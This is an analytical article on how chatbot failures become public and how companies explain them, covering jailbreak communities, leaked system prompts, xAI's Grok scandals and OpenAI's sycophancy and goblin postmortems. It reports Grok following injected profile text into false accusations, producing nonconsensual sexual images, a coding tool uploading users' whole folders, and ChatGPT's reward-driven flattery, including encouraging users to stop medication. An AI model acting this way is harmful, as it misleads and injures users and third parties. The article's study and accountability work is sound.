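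On Thursday the Grok account on X called the "pure word salad" a "rare temporary generation glitch" and added that xAI's status page showed all services fully operational, with no incidents. This reassurance is hard to interpret because status pages mostly record whether a service is running, and a chatbot can be running while it returns nonsense. The reply also advised users to start a fresh chat or regenerate the answer. That worked for most people, according to TecnoAndroid, although some complained that the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page.

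The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) quoted this reply as a company statement. But the account that posted it is the one the chatbot uses to answer people, and Gizmodo warned that asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning is "like asking a dog to do math". A language model can produce a phrase like "rare temporary generation glitch" without access to the engineers' findings. The same misunderstanding appears in *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in the public AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, says that xAI acknowledged the fault as a temporary bug. TecnoAndroid found no explanation from xAI beyond the chatbot's reply, and no figure for how many users were affected.

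## What jailbreak communities reveal

The users who got gibberish from Grok Lite could not produce it on demand, and neither could TechCrunch. A *jailbreak* is an input written to make a chatbot break its developer's rules, and people have shared jailbreaks online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. When one works, they often publish the exact input so that others can try it right away. Outsiders can therefore often verify a jailbreak more easily than an ordinary user's screenshot. Companies can also dismiss it more easily, because somebody caused the failure on purpose.

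### Who writes jailbreaks

For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking chatbots in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the most active posters first and asked each for other names. The interviewees' employers included Microsoft, Google, several universities and a weed farm. Most attacked chatbots in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some hoped it would help them find work, and many mentioned the attention a good post could bring. Many also worried about harm, and one wanted people to understand that the safeguards "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent.

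Inie and colleagues call the activity non-malicious, but that partly reflects their sample. They recruited people who published their results openly, and they concede that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime in an interview.

Most people who post jailbreaks are amateurs, judging by an early collection. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of those accounts posted only one, while 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The paper's 131 "jailbreak communities" are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people.

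Ordinary users try to get round refusals too. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. More than half had never been refused, so roughly two in three of those who had been refused tried to get past it. Those who tried cited entertainment, testing the limits and wanting the information about equally often. This broad definition includes a participant who was writing a book with a gory scene and probably many people who merely rephrased a question, so the 28% should not be read as the share of users who are attackers.

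Some users jailbreak other people's bots. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes how people can use jailbreaks to expose social media accounts they suspect of being automated.

Writing a jailbreak does not always take much skill. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a study in which 92 people of varied expertise wrote jailbreaks. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, people without special training succeeded, though those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations.

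Jailbreaks seem to work much less often now, however. In 2023, Shen, Chen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free ChatGPT, and found that they worked 69% of the time on average. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that jailbreaks from Discord worked 2.8% of the time and those from Reddit 2.1%. The two studies tested different prompts on different models, so the size of the fall is uncertain. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues recruited 71 people to attack shopping chatbots. On average, 4.0% of their attacks succeeded, or 14.2% when AI agents helped.

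### Broken safeguards and leaked instructions

Jailbreakers expose broken safeguards and developers' hidden instructions. When a chatbot writes something its developer forbids, the output is evidence that the model can produce the text and that the safeguard does not always stop it. This matters if the company has claimed that its model refuses such requests.

Evidence that a safeguard is broken can be very good because other people can repeat the attempt. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where, from early 2023 to 2024, users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked, which provided a crude replication test.

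A company can strengthen its safeguards without saying so. Shen, Chen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but when they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, a research group, had acknowledged the report. Yet after OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks the researchers tested worked less than a tenth of the time. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

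A leaked system prompt is better evidence of what the developer decided. The Bing instructions that Marvin von Hagen published, for example, revealed the codename Sydney, which outsiders could then ask about. In 2024, security researchers at Tenable got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to disclose its system prompt. If several people get the same long text in separate conversations, they can be fairly confident it is real, because a model inventing its instructions would probably invent different ones each time.

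An extracted system prompt helps establish the cause of a failure, as it did when users found Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. It can also suggest that the developer knew of a problem, since a developer that writes a rule against a behaviour has probably seen or at least expected it. But the prompt does not reveal how the model was trained or what classifiers are used with it. Developers can make extraction unnecessary by publishing their prompts, as xAI has since done with Grok's.

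The Reddit users who traced Rufus to Anthropic's Claude were partly right. Amazon describes Rufus as a mix of Claude Sonnet, its own Nova models and a custom model, with a router that chooses among them according to the question. So a user who got a bad answer from Rufus still could not tell whether it came from Anthropic's model or one of Amazon's.

### When a company blames the user

Microsoft said that Bing had to "be prompted/provoked" into its strange replies. When Grok began ranking Elon Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" for some of its answers. A company that says this is attributing the failure to users' prompts, often correctly. It is also implying that customers who don't try to cause the failure won't see it. Even if both claims are true, the company may still have been responsible for preventing the failure.

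On a Tuesday in August 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would repeat a user's profile word for word if asked. They filled their profiles with outrageous statements and got Grok to publicly post false accusations of sexual crime against Musk and a call for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*. Much of the material later disappeared from X. When asked to explain, Grok called itself the victim of a "prompt-injection glitch". That explanation is no more trustworthy than the one it gave for its word salad that month.

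The defence of provocation correctly explains what caused the posts. Users wrote the words, so the posts are not evidence of what Grok would say about Musk unprovoked. But someone scrolling past saw an accusation from Grok's account and may not have known that the words came from a user's profile.

Provocation should excuse the company unless an ordinary or malicious user could cause the same result and that result would harm the user or somebody else. The Grok episode meets both conditions, because the trick needed no skill and the posts publicly accused a real person of a crime. Musk owns the site and can reply to a huge audience, but a schoolteacher targeted by the same trick would have neither advantage.

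Inie and colleagues noticed that their interviewees judged harm partly by who was exposed to the output. If a private chatbot says something rude and "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" one of them asked. Similarly, the visitor who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to offer a Tahoe for a dollar knew exactly what he was doing, and any loss would have fallen on the dealer, so the dealer could fairly say that its chatbot had not misled a customer. Air Canada could not say this. According to Fast Company, its chatbot invented a refund rule, and a customer who had asked an ordinary question bought full-price tickets because of it. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this.

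The same amount of provocation can excuse one chatbot failure but not another. Inie and colleagues give the example of a user who needs twenty messages to goad a model into abuse and will hardly be shocked by the result. A model that reveals sensitive information after twenty messages is still dangerous, because nobody can predict when it will do so again.

Blaming the user is least convincing when the victim never used the chatbot. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* reports that after users had Grok make sexualised images of women without their consent, X warned on January 3, 2026 that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Holding those users responsible is reasonable, but the product is also at fault for making such images so readily. The detection firm Copyleaks estimated at one point that Grok was producing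 about one a minute, according to IBTimes UK.

The harm is harder to judge when a jailbreak yields dangerous information. Fast Company reports that researchers got Rufus to list places to obtain dangerous chemicals after it had refused to help a customer find an item of clothing. If a search engine would have produced the same list, the answer did little damage, though it embarrassed Amazon. The American government treated a case in June 2026 as much more serious. It restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models because of a jailbreak reportedly found by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic then blocked public access to the models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Willison (2026) reports that the security expert Kate Moussouris disputed that the finding was a jailbreak. If she was right, the researchers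 had simply used the model, and it makes little sense to say they provoked it.

Companies may object that this test is too strict, since a determined person can misuse almost anything. The objection has some merit when an attack takes rare skill and gains the attacker little. A low success rate is a weaker defense, because an attacker can try many jailbreaks. *PrompTrend* measured a 2.8% success rate for jailbreaks from Discord. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 different jailbreaks has about a 94% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent, which they probably are not entirely.

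### What followed a ban on Reddit

The best-known jailbreak forum, Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members when Shen, Chen and colleagues studied it in 2023. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). In its notice, Reddit cited a rule against interfering with the site's normal use and did not elaborate, which led some users to speculate about its data deals with AI companies.

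A more obvious reason for the ban was that a user had posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another had replied with an AI-generated deepfake. The Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025), relaying an investigation by WIRED, reported that Reddit removed both posts after WIRED raised them, and that it had banned the subreddit, apparently this one. PiunikaWeb thought the ban looked like part of a coordinated effort, because X was about to forbid jailbreaking in its terms of service and GitHub was removing jailbreak collections, but timing alone is weak evidence of coordination.

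Displaced members moved to Discord, according to PiunikaWeb. Discord was already where *PrompTrend* had first found 43% of the jailbreaks it tracked, and it is much harder for reporters to search. Shen, Chen and colleagues found Discord posters asking others not to share their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection, and one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. *Blind Compliance* (November 2026) still describes jailbreaks as freely available and widely distributed within these communities, and little studied outside them. So the ban probably reduced the public's view of jailbreaking more than it hindered the jailbreakers. Even so, Reddit could hardly have kept hosting requests to undress strangers.

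### What jailbreakers do not look for

Jailbreakers learn from a refusal that there is a rule to break, and they can tell whether an attempt has worked by whether the chatbot still refuses. Wrong advice gives no such signal. If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of paracetamol, there is no refusal to get round, and only someone who knows the right dose will notice the failure.

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed described games with goals such as getting a chatbot to give a drug recipe or suggest cannibalism, and any player can tell at once when such a goal is met. The interviewees also cared about bias and falsehood, and some listed them among the risks they hoped to expose. But one conversation seldom proves bias, and comparing several hundred loan letters written for men and for women has little appeal as a game.

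Researchers who study jailbreaks have a similar blind spot. Shen, Chen and colleagues included health, legal and financial questions among their forbidden subjects, and counted an attack as successful if the model answered the question, so an accurate answer about a drug and a dangerously wrong one would both count as successes. The models also answered many of the legal and financial questions without a jailbreak, so no safeguard was blocking those answers.

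Jailbreakers also publish mostly their successes, so their posts don't show how often attacks fail. The four responsible AI practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what testers had covered and whether an attack still worked after a fix. Forum members can often answer the second question because they retry old prompts, but nobody there tracks which subjects remain untested.

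## What can still be denied after a public failure

Once other people have confirmed a chatbot's failure, the company can still dispute the cause, the extent and what it knew beforehand. Grok is a useful test case because its replies on X are public by default. Elon Musk's companies can delete a reply, but they are unlikely to convince anyone that it never appeared.

Grok caused four scandals between February 2025 and January 2026. In the first, users found an instruction that made it ignore some critics of Musk. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white South African farmers, in replies about other subjects. In July it praised Adolf Hitler. Around New Year 2026 it made sexualised images of real women and apparent children for users who asked.

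| Episode | What the company admitted | Whom or what it blamed | What it left unanswered | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: ignored sources | The instruction existed and went against its values | An employee who had come from OpenAI | Whether the employee acted alone | The wording of the instruction |
| May 2025: "white genocide" | Someone changed the prompt on May 14 | An "unauthorized modification" by a person it did not name | Who did it, and how that person got access | The off-topic replies, which two news outlets reproduced |
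| July 2025: antisemitic posts | Its own instructions caused "horrific" posts | "Deprecated code", and extremist posts by X users | Where the old instructions came from | The posts, and a separate published line that allowed "politically incorrect" claims |
| January 2026: sexualised images | Very little, though X announced limits | Users, and "adversarial hacking" | How many images there were, and what it knew before launch | The images, and estimates of their number |

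### Blaming an employee

Users easily found the February instruction because xAI left Grok's system prompt open to them. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who blamed an employee for it, added in another post that this person came from OpenAI, a rival, and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", Fortune reported. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a since-deleted tweet in which Babuschkin wrote that xAI leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. Users still could not check from the prompt whether the employee had acted alone.

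Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. Grok had earlier named Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X. In tests in April it no longer did, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected controls that users can't see, such as further training of the model, but a new model version or different search results might also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about those other controls too.

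On May 14, New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented Grok making remarks about white genocide in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a picture of a dog. CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed the behaviour. Their checks became more useful later, because X appears to have deleted many of the replies.

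xAI responded about two days later. It announced that someone had got round its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and changed the prompt to make Grok give a "specific response on a political topic". The company did not name the person or disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* added that xAI had not explained how an unauthorised person got such access, or why nobody noticed at first. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers round the clock.

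An unauthorised edit is plausible, since one person with access can change a system prompt in minutes. But this was xAI's second such explanation in three months, and Musk had often promoted the claims Grok was repeating. The public evidence fits an employee acting alone about as well as one acting on a superior's wishes, and only xAI's internal records could settle which it was.

On May 15 Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. By May 19 xAI had not clarified whether the same edit had caused this second fault. The edited prompt would have helped outsiders judge, but Heise found mostly technical instructions and no sign of political influence in the prompts xAI published, so the company had apparently left that version out.

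### Instructions that nobody had seen

Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another new line told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. On the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were already complaining about the media line. The same day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and that afternoon xAI switched off its replies on X.

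Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the Grok team apologised late that Friday and blamed an update that had introduced "deprecated code". xAI said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and added old instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours. It said staff experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to echo users' hate speech.

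This explanation is much better than the one in May. It gives times, a mechanism and the text of the instructions, and the 16 hours fit the moment when xAI switched the replies off. It puts none of the blame on the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI had published a few days earlier. The timing gives xAI some support, since that line had been in place for about two days before the trouble peaked. But The Decoder reported that after the antisemitic posts, xAI removed such permissions from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use. That suggests the company wasn't sure the line was harmless, and both sets of instructions may have contributed.

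Outsiders could not test xAI's account, because the company had never published the instructions it blamed. Willison searched the history of the public prompts for one of the three lines and did not find it. The word "deprecated" implies that xAI had once used these instructions on purpose, perhaps before it began publishing prompts in May, but there is no public record of when or why. Willison called xAI's manual updates to the public copy clearly inadequate and proposed updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

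xAI's chronology also reflects badly on the monitoring it had promised in May. Its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and did not switch the account off until 3:13 that afternoon.

### What the published prompts explained

The published prompts did help outsiders explain a slower change in Grok's politics. New York Times reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under each prompt xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, its answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the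 right. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

The reporters' test is good evidence of cause, since they could change the instructions and compare the answers. Musk had also announced his intention in June, when he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. But the method works only with instructions that outsiders have. Outsiders could not use it to test xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts until xAI disclosed the old lines, and even then only xAI could confirm how its software had combined them with the rest of the prompt.

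The prompts were useful again a week later, when the new Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked up what Musk or the company had said. Willison (2025) found the fix on GitHub, a new line in the prompt requiring "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. At the same time, xAI had to fix a fault that led Grok 4 to search the internet when users asked for its surname and find the joke about MechaHitler.

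xAI still publishes more than most of its rivals, or did until recently. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regularly releasing its prompts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta released none for their leading systems. Anthropic has published those of its Claude apps since August 2024. However, a copy of xAI's GitHub page from that autumn gives September 2 as the date of the last update to the prompts. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, put the last change at six months earlier. This is a weak source, because it gives only a rounded figure. If it is right, xAI published no new prompt during the January scandal. The files SourcePulse lists cover Grok's chat, search and explanation features and its account on X, with no separate prompt for image editing,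 so they would probably have explained little anyway.

### Counting the images of January 2026

On December 24, 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit other people's pictures with Grok without the poster's permission. Users began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or undress them, and it posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply on December 31 after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

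Outsiders could estimate the number of images because they were public posts. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between December 31 and January 8, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify images of women and one to identify sexual ones, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and found 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of them probably of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that makes about three million sexualised images, including an estimated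 23,338 of children.

With only 101 cases in the sample, chance alone could put the true number of images of children anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The classification matters more, because the CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and used AI to help sort the images, and a picture does not prove a person's age or whether she consented. Some adult performers had asked Grok for sexualised images to market themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children*. Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images were made without consent, a fraction chosen to be generous to xAI, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

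Nobody could count the images that users made privately in Grok's separate app or on its website. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse imagery, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to the publication Indicator. Researchers also face obstacles on X itself. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from studying such images. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

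X did not deny that the images existed. xAI answered press inquiries with the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to Fortune (2026). Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that one employee, Parsa Tajik, thanked a user on X for raising the problem and wrote that the team was "looking into" tighter guardrails. X threatened to punish users who made illegal content.

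According to DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, Musk wrote on January 14 that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" and blamed "adversarial hacking". The CCDH had counted children in swimwear and underwear, so his narrow denial could be true even if the CCDH's estimate was exactly right. His claim of hacking is harder to defend, because "put her in a bikini" is a plain request and Grok did as users asked.

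The evidence of prior knowledge is less direct. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates media for children, found that people had used Grok's account to make sexual deepfakes of real people since the summer of 2025. If so, X had months of public examples to learn from before it released the editing feature. The Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that xAI ignored warnings about the legal and ethical risks and had a much smaller safety team than comparable companies. The public could not have learned of those warnings from posts on X.

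### An apology that anyone could order

While xAI was barely answering reporters, several newsrooms reported that Grok had apologised. Newsweek said so in its headline, and Reuters attributed an admission of "safeguard lapses" to the chatbot, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. The apology expressed deep regret for an image of two girls, estimated their ages at 12 to 16, and ended with the promise that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues."

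Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that Grok wrote the apology after a user asked for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok replied that the image was "just pixels" and that people who couldn't handle innovation should perhaps log off. Others got the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character.

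A company statement matters because someone with authority decided to make it. Reporters can question that person, and a court or regulator can hold the company to its promises. A language model that writes an apology lacks that authority and can't change its own safeguards. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told PBS that Grok had acknowledged she did not consent, promised to stop and then produced more images of her. Five days after the supposed apology, WIRED saw Grok publish at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various stages of undress in under five minutes.

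Generated text can still be partly true. Grok also wrote that xAI was improving its safeguards. Tajik had written much the same, and Grok may have picked this up from his post. In May 2025 Grok told CNBC that it was not programmed to promote white genocide, but it told other users that it had instructions to treat the theory as real. xAI's later statement made the second answer look closer to the truth, though neither answer was strong evidence at the time.

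Readers can easily confuse posts that Grok generates with statements that xAI staff write, because xAI has used the same account for both. The xAI team wrote the July 2025 apology that appeared on Grok's account, and Maginative told readers that it seemed to be an official statement. A post that answers a stranger's request is almost certainly generated. A standalone post with details that only the company could know is more likely to come from staff, though the company should confirm it elsewhere. The same confusion arose in August 2026 over Grok's explanation of its own gibberish.

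xAI need not have planned any of this to benefit from it. Readers saw headlines about an apology and urgent repairs when the company had issued no apology and had announced no repair.

### Repairs, explanations and a rise in downloads

In 2025 xAI usually corrected the behaviour that users exposed quickly. It removed the February instruction once people pointed it out, stopped the May replies within hours and switched Grok's replies off after 16 hours in July. It was much slower in January 2026. X waited until January 8 to restrict image requests on Grok's account to paying users. On January 14, two weeks after the surge, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into bikinis or other revealing clothing. These restrictions did not cover the app or website.

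One reason may be that image safeguards are harder to fix than a bad line in a prompt. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told PBS that users are very creative at getting round them. But X could have switched the feature off while it worked on the problem, as xAI had done with Grok's replies in July. Google did the same with Gemini's image feature in 2024, after it generated pictures of Black and Asian Nazis.

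The scandal may also have been good for business. Downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in early January, according to Liberal.gr's summary of the Post investigation. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the site's highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. Big news stories also bring people to X, so neither figure proves that the images attracted the new users. Even so, a company that gains customers during a scandal has less reason to act quickly.

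DiResta and Szóka argue that foreign regulators and sustained public outrage forced Musk to act, and the timeline mostly supports them. On January 2, India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene content. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation. Harrison Dupré (2026) records in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* that X's January 14 announcement included a plan to block such images in places where they are illegal. A company that had simply changed its mind would have had no reason to limit the block to those places. Exposure helped because regulators could see the images. It helped much less with the app and website, where X had left the feature running and few outsiders could see the results.

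Exposure led xAI to make real repairs in 2025, not only to change its explanations. The explanations improved from February to July and then nearly stopped. Exposure seems to have done less to prevent new failures. The reviews and monitoring that xAI promised in May did not keep the old instructions out of Grok's prompt in July, and in December X released an image editor that would undress strangers on request.

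In July 2026 xAI again fixed a problem better than it explained it. Users discovered that its Grok coding tool could upload the entire folder they ran it in, and one reported that it had uploaded his password database, documents and photographs. xAI disabled the feature, Musk promised to delete the uploaded data, and the company published the tool's code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, had still not seen an official explanation of why the tool uploaded the files.

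## Why some public failures get a detailed explanation

Outsiders could not test Microsoft's explanation of Sydney, and xAI explained almost nothing about the images of January 2026. OpenAI has twice explained a public failure in much more detail. In May 2025 it explained why ChatGPT had begun to flatter its users, and in April 2026 why its models kept mentioning goblins. Both times it named a cause in the model's training, and the first time it also admitted that some of its testers had had doubts before the release.

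### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users quickly complained of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

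Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT wrote lines in praise of hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the update also encouraged users to stop taking their medication. They call sycophancy a "virality-friendly" problem because it seemed to affect everybody and anyone could easily produce a funny or alarming example. Some users deliberately provoked such examples, but so many others had encountered the flattery in ordinary use that OpenAI did not try to blame adversarial prompting.

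Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to dampen the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. That week it published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the users who had spoken up. It promised, among other things, to let people choose from several default personalities. It later did so, and training for one of those personalities produced the goblins.

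Few critics were satisfied with OpenAI's explanation. A user on the company's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected that it sidestepped the core concern. Zvi Mowshowitz called it "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. Willison also found it thin in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, but thought it more notable that OpenAI had published anything about the fault on its news site. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

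### What the tests had shown

On May 2, OpenAI published a much longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of a chatbot's training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating combines several *reward signals*, which may measure whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

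A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is (1 − *w*) × *m* + *w* × *u*, where *m* is the main signal, *u* is the score from users' feedback and *w* is the weight on that feedback. Suppose also that a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on *m* and 3 points higher on *u*. With *w* at 0.2, the frank answer wins by 1 point. With *w* at 0.5, the flattering answer wins by half a point. The flattering answer wins whenever *w* is above 0.4, even though its scores on *m* and *u* stay the same. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

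Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. But some expert testers who had talked with the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. It released the update based on the users' preference, despite the testers' doubts, and on May 2 it said this was "the wrong call".

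The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and the training had just begun to reward those ratings. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on that measure.

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would sometimes have volunteers try a new version first. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations, which it had failed to do in April. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was delighted with OpenAI's second account and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

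### What employees added

The second account was detailed but incomplete. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. Both statements can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but readers of OpenAI's account would still have thought that the testers had noticed something vaguer than they had.

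OpenAI also said little about its commercial reasons for preferring this version. According to four employees, users who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, which mattered a great deal to the product team. OpenAI included "usage patterns" in a general list of what its A/B tests record, but did not report the usage results for this version.

The repair was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which it probably was compared with the April update. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

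An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it, but OpenAI did not mention the emails in either post. In late April, users could show that ChatGPT was flattering them, but they had no way of knowing about the emails, the Slack channel or the figures on returning users. These became public about seven months later, because employees talked to reporters.

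### Where the goblins came from

The fault that OpenAI explained in most detail was one of its least serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, begins with the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. The check showed that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often. The company did not find these increases especially alarming.

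With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI checked which of ChatGPT's optional personalities the creature mentions came from. One called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

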